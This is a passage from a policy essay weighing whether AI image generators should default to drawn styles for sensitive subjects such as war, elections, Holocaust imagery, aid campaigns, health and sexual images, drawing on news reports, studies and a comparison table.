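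Users would also need to know that the rule exists. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Google Nanobana Pro refuses to edit or to generate Photorealisitc Persons* (2026), a German branding agency complained that realistic fashion models were suddenly coming out heavily stylised whatever the prompt. A photographer wrote that skin now looked as if it had plastic wrap over it. Google staff asked for examples, and the agency later reported some improvement. The agency, which had client projects under way, suspected new EU rules. Nobody established the cause, and it may have been an ordinary fault, but one sentence of explanation would have saved the agency some trouble.

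Finally, the generator could record that a user had asked for realism on a sensitive subject. If the record were in the file's provenance metadata, a picture editor might learn from it that the user had turned down a drawing, but a screenshot would remove it. A log on the company's own servers would survive a screenshot and could help the company find accounts that repeatedly override the default to make fake disaster images. But the log would also show which users had made realistic pictures of police violence, and a government might demand it. Recording the subject and the choice without the full prompt would reduce that risk.

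### News, war and disaster

A Google Earth feature released at the end of July 2026 shows why such a rule might be useful. It let people add AI-generated scenes to satellite and aerial imagery, and Google withdrew it a day later. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the researcher Henk van Ess asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and that the tool refused none of these requests. Brumfiel's organisation, NPR, easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of floods around the US Capitol.

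Google replied that the pictures carried its SynthID watermark and did not appear in the main map for other users. But people were already sharing screenshots, and *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reports that viewers couldn't see the watermark.

Fake satellite images are particularly harmful because investigators use real ones to check other evidence. Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, fake images of a damaged American base in Bahrain circulated in Iranian media. Real satellite images later showed that the base was damaged, though not in the way the fakes showed. As with the hospital in Jamaica, the fakes depicted a real event.

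Producing drawings by default would have suited this product well. Hong reports that Google had planning proposals and historical reconstructions in mind. A planner can show a proposed stadium as a sketch over a photograph of the real site, and a drawn fire on Kharg Island would fool hardly anyone. Viewers could see where the photograph ended and the drawing began.

Some newsrooms already restrict photorealistic AI images more than illustrations. RMIT University's *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation* describes interviews with 20 photo editors and people in similar jobs at 16 media organisations in Europe, Australia and the United States. Five of the organisations barred staff from generating images with AI, though three of those barred only photorealistic ones. Some others allowed AI images when the story was about AI. Many of the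 editors were happy to use AI for illustrations that didn't look like photographs, and *Generative AI & Journalism* (2025) reports the same preference among news workers. Sixteen organisations is a small sample, only a little over a third of them had a policy on AI images, and many have probably written or changed one since.

A newsroom's rules about what its staff may make with AI don't stop it from publishing AI-generated pictures made elsewhere. Dudley-Nicholson's *News outlets risk using fake photos without AI policies* reports that some Australian outlets republished AI-generated pictures of the war in Gaza that people had uploaded to Adobe's stock library without saying that AI had made them. A default against photorealism in the generator would take effect before such pictures reached the library.

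Turning away from photorealism in sensitive subjects would take little new technology. The Verge's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* describes a test in which Google's generator readily produced images of a plane flying into the twin towers and a gunman hiding in Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot, in both cartoon and photorealistic versions. Google would only have to offer the cartoon first. But a drawn default would deal with only part of the problem. Researchers at QUT (2025) point out that AI pictures mislead because people take images in quickly and uncritically, which was already true of photographs. People also passed off old storm clips as Hurricane Melissa without using a generator.

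### Elections and real people

Policies on images of real people have often depended on how realistic the images are. In 2024 Google's Gemini refused to make photorealistic images of public figures, according to a Verge article republished by TechYes. OpenAI (2025) listed photorealism among the new risks when it built image generation into ChatGPT, but loosened its rules at the same time. The new policy, quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation*, allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, and aimed to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect. An opt-out list avoids that decision, but people have to know about the list to join it, and often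 they join only after someone has faked an image of them.

OpenAI was stricter with video. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that at launch the video generator would not depict public figures from a text prompt, and would show other real people only if they had opted in through a feature that recorded their consent. Of these policies, this comes closest to verifying a right to realism. The consent rule works well for ordinary people, because few have any reason to agree to a fake video of themselves taking a bribe, but it works badly for satire because politicians won't agree to such videos either.

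For depictions of politicians, a drawn style works better than refusing the request or requiring the politician's consent. A cartoon of a candidate pocketing money is an accusation, but it doesn't look like proof. Gemini's rules, as The Verge described them, ban all depictions of the president, which prevents harmless caricatures as well as fake confessions.

Other fakes show invented people. VentureBeat, citing the New York Times, describes political campaigns that post realistic videos in which such people pose as ordinary Americans and support President Trump. Opt-out lists and consent checks don't apply to people who don't exist. Defaulting to a drawn style could help, because viewers wouldn't mistake a drawn farmer for a real voter. But the recogniser would have to detect that the request was political, and a campaign could generate a realistic video of a farmer chatting about the weather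 and add the political speech later.

### Historical atrocities

In January 2026 German concentration camp memorials and many other institutions published an open letter about AI-generated pictures of Nazi camps, reproduced in Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). The memorials describe fake reunions between prisoners and liberators, and crying children behind barbed wire. Some of the people who make these pictures want clicks and advertising money, while others want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. A historian at the Hamburg memorials said in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026) that these posts appeared once a minute on some sites. OECD's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Cause Distress and Distort History on Social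 Media* (2025) summarises a BBC investigation that found a network of spammers who profited from them.

Some of the pictures give real people false faces. One viral image showed a small girl on a tricycle and identified her as a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* describes a Facebook page that took biographies from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts and paired them with AI-generated portraits. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* found posts containing real photographs of victims that had been altered with AI, and cites a museum spokesman's warning that such fakes could help Holocaust deniers.

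A drawn style would remove one of these harms. Nobody would file a drawing of the girl as an archive photograph, and fewer people would learn to doubt real photographs. This doubt matters a great deal to the memorials, which report that viewers increasingly question authentic documents.

Turning away from photorealism would do little about the other problems. The director of the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial described images of well-fed prisoners, meant to suggest that the camps weren't so bad. A drawing could suggest the same thing. Invented reunions would still turn murder into sentimental entertainment, and the families of victims would still see strangers earn money from it. Drawings can treat the subject seriously, as Art Spiegelman's comic *Maus* does when it tells a survivor's story with mice and cats, but Spiegelman based it on his father's testimony. The memorials'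 demand that platforms stop paying click farms' accounts would probably do more about the click farms than any change of style. The memorials also want platforms to label all AI-generated content and remove it when the label is missing.

### Aid and charity campaigns

In 2023 Amnesty International used AI-generated pictures to promote a report on police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests. In one, riot police seize a woman wrapped in the national flag. The faces are slightly blurred and the flag's colours are in the wrong order. USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors* reports that Amnesty said it had wanted to protect real protesters from reprisals, had disclosed the use of AI in text beside the pictures, and had deliberately left in imperfections to distinguish them from photographs. Photojournalists objected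 anyway, and Amnesty deleted the pictures.

Amnesty had tried to make its pictures look machine-made, but the signs were too faint. An AI illustration would have protected the protesters just as well, and viewers wouldn't have had to check the order of the stripes on a flag to tell it wasn't a photograph. But it wouldn't have answered every objection. Jumbert, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, writes that critics worried about confusion but complained mainly about the damage to Amnesty's credibility. A photojournalist who thinks a human rights group shouldn't publish AI images at all would presumably dislike an AI drawing too. Hiring a human illustrator could have avoided both complaints, but would have cost more.

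Charities kept using such pictures. Down (2025) reports in *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* that the researcher Arsenii Alenichev collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns. People in the field attributed the use of these images to shrinking budgets and the difficulty of getting consent. The United Nations removed a video in which AI re-enacted sexual violence, including a Burundian woman's testimony, after the Guardian asked about it. Plan International used AI-generated images of girls in a 2023 campaign against child marriage to protect real girls' privacy, but by 2025 it advised its staff against using AI to depict individual children.

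Researchers at the University of East Anglia analysed 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations. Nearly 70% looked photorealistic. Captions disclosed the use of AI for 85%, but the charities were still criticised. Of more than 400 public comments, 141 were about AI ethics and authenticity, 122 about the quality of the pictures, and only 80 about the humanitarian cause. The researchers didn't compare public reactions to drawings and realistic images, so drawn campaigns might have met the same response. WWF Denmark, for example, was criticised for promoting sustainability with energy-intensive tools, a complaint unrelated to realism.

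A drawn default would also leave the stereotypes intact. Alenichev lists the usual elements as children with empty plates and cracked earth, all of which a sketch can include. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, argues that clear AI markings on stock pictures make the trend more alarming, since buyers know the pictures are AI-generated and want them anyway. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* defines the problem partly by style, as synthetic images that imitate documentary photographs of people in crisis. A drawing falls outside that definition, but it may still invite pity for people it has reduced to their suffering. The University of East Anglia researchers suggest that charities let the communities concerned help write the prompts and approve the results, which addresses the stereotype directly.

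### Health

Drawings can do harm, most clearly in health. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their research with a generated cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication. They point out that its child-friendly style and everyday setting may encourage people to copy the behaviour. A photograph of the same scene would probably appeal less to a child. If a generator turned every health request into a friendly cartoon, it could make some bad advice more effective.

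*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* reports a test of ten image generators on five themes, including vaping as healthy and alcohol as safe in pregnancy. Reviewers judged that 521 of the 1,000 attempts produced a potentially harmful picture. The rate was 0% for ChatGPT and 98% for Reve. These pictures make a habit look attractive, as advertisements do, even when viewers don't mistake them for evidence, so the suitable remedy is to refuse the request or change its message.

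Using drawings instead of photorealistic images does help against false evidence about health, such as a fake photograph of an injury that a vaccine supposedly caused.

### Sexual images and children

Changing the style is the wrong remedy for sexual images of real people, because they can do harm without deceiving anyone. The test should be whether the person consented, and a generator that can't establish consent should refuse the request.

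xAI changed its rules only after the harm had become public. DW reports that in January 2026, after a global outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, X announced measures to stop its chatbot Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The rule applied to paying subscribers as well. For generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, however, X blocked users only in places where such pictures are illegal. That second rule follows the law of the user's country, and the consent of the person shown doesn't come into it.

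Children cannot consent, and no visual style makes a sexual image of a child acceptable. Requests for such images can be hard to recognise, however. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that generators' refusal rates differed between prompts that stated a girl's age and prompts that only implied it. The study also raises the concern that generators may refuse less often for girls of some races than for others. OpenAI checks pictures as well as words. When its system detects a possible minor in an upload to Sora 2, it applies tighter limits to everything made from that upload.

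For ordinary pictures of children, image generators could default to drawings instead of photorealistic images. A parent who wants a storybook about a daughter's first day at school would lose little, and fewer realistic synthetic pictures of real children would circulate.

### Who needs realism

A medical teacher may need a realistic picture of a rash, because students have to recognise it on real skin and a drawing simplifies it. But a generated picture can look realistic and still be inaccurate, since it shows a plausible rash that no patient ever had. A specialist should check it before students learn from it.

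According to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, OpenAI promotes its generator's command of different visual styles as useful for storyboards and game prototypes. A drawn default would often suit film-makers, who have long drawn their storyboards. But a director deciding how to light a bombed street needs an image closer to the finished shot, and does not intend to present it as news.

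Satire sometimes depends on realism, as Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris did. People who reconstruct events that nobody could photograph have a stronger case for using it. The Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn used AI to illustrate former detainees' descriptions of the camps on Manus and Nauru, where journalists could not take pictures. Jumbert describes the firm's purpose sympathetically but doubts that pictures that aren't real can document real events. When judges ban cameras, courtroom artists make drawings that nobody mistakes for photographs. The detainees' accounts might have been just as powerful if illustrated with drawings, and harder to dismiss as fakes.

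Protecting witnesses sometimes requires realistic synthetic faces, but not always. The altered faces in *Welcome to Chechnya* kept the subjects' own expressions, which a drawing would have lost. The Norwegian charity A Drop in the Ocean used an AI-generated image of a refugee girl in a fundraising campaign and explained that this protected real children. But as Jumbert notes, its other photographs already protected people by mostly showing them from behind or at a distance, and the charity wanted a face because faces attract attention.

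*Keep It CALM* (2026) recommends judging image generators' safeguards by how well they preserve permitted educational, medical, artistic and historical uses, as well as by what they block. A company testing drawings as the default for sensitive subjects could start with *OVERT* (2025), a collection of 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. It could count how many of the harmless prompts produced drawings, and how many extra steps a user needed to get a photorealistic image.

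### A default or a restriction

Whether a default is enough depends on who makes the harmful pictures in each subject, and on how many honest users need a photograph.

| Subject | What a drawn default would do | What a restriction would add | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, war and disaster | Stop careless fakes, while deceivers ask again | Stop deceivers who use that tool, but also flood drills and film planning | Default, with a restriction inside maps and similar records |
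| Elections and public figures | Leave caricature free and make false evidence less common | Stop more false evidence, but also realistic satire | Default |
| Private people | Make casual fakes less convincing | Block fakes of people who never agreed, but also pictures they wanted | Restriction unless the person consents |
| Historical atrocities | Little, because click farms would override it | Keep false photographs out of archives, but hinder film-makers | Restriction, with exceptions for museums and film-makers |
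| Aid campaigns | Make charities decide whether they need realism | Prevent some legitimate reconstructions | Default |
| Health | Reduce false evidence, and perhaps make bad advice friendlier | Block medical teaching | Default, with refusal of dangerous advice |
| Sexual images of real people | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Refusal without consent, and always for children |

The Google Earth feature justifies a restriction because it was in a program people open to see what is really there. Van Ess objected that the fakes would come from the tool people use to check pictures. A planner who needed a photorealistic stadium could still make one with another tool. The same reasoning would apply to an image generator inside a police evidence system or a news agency's photo library.

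The choice between a default and a restriction is closer for atrocities. The main makers of fake camp photographs appear to be businesses that post in bulk, and they could override a default by adding one instruction to a script they reuse thousands of times. A restriction would at least force them to find another generator. But it would also make the company decide which events count as atrocities, and governments that dispute a genocide would press the company to leave it off the list. A default avoids much of that pressure, since a user who disagrees with the company's choice can still get the picture.

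The case for making drawings the default for news and disaster images rests on the untested assumption that many fakes begin with people who would have accepted a drawing. A company could test this by offering a random group of users the drawn version first, then counting how many asked for a photorealistic version and how many of those images later appeared in fact checks.
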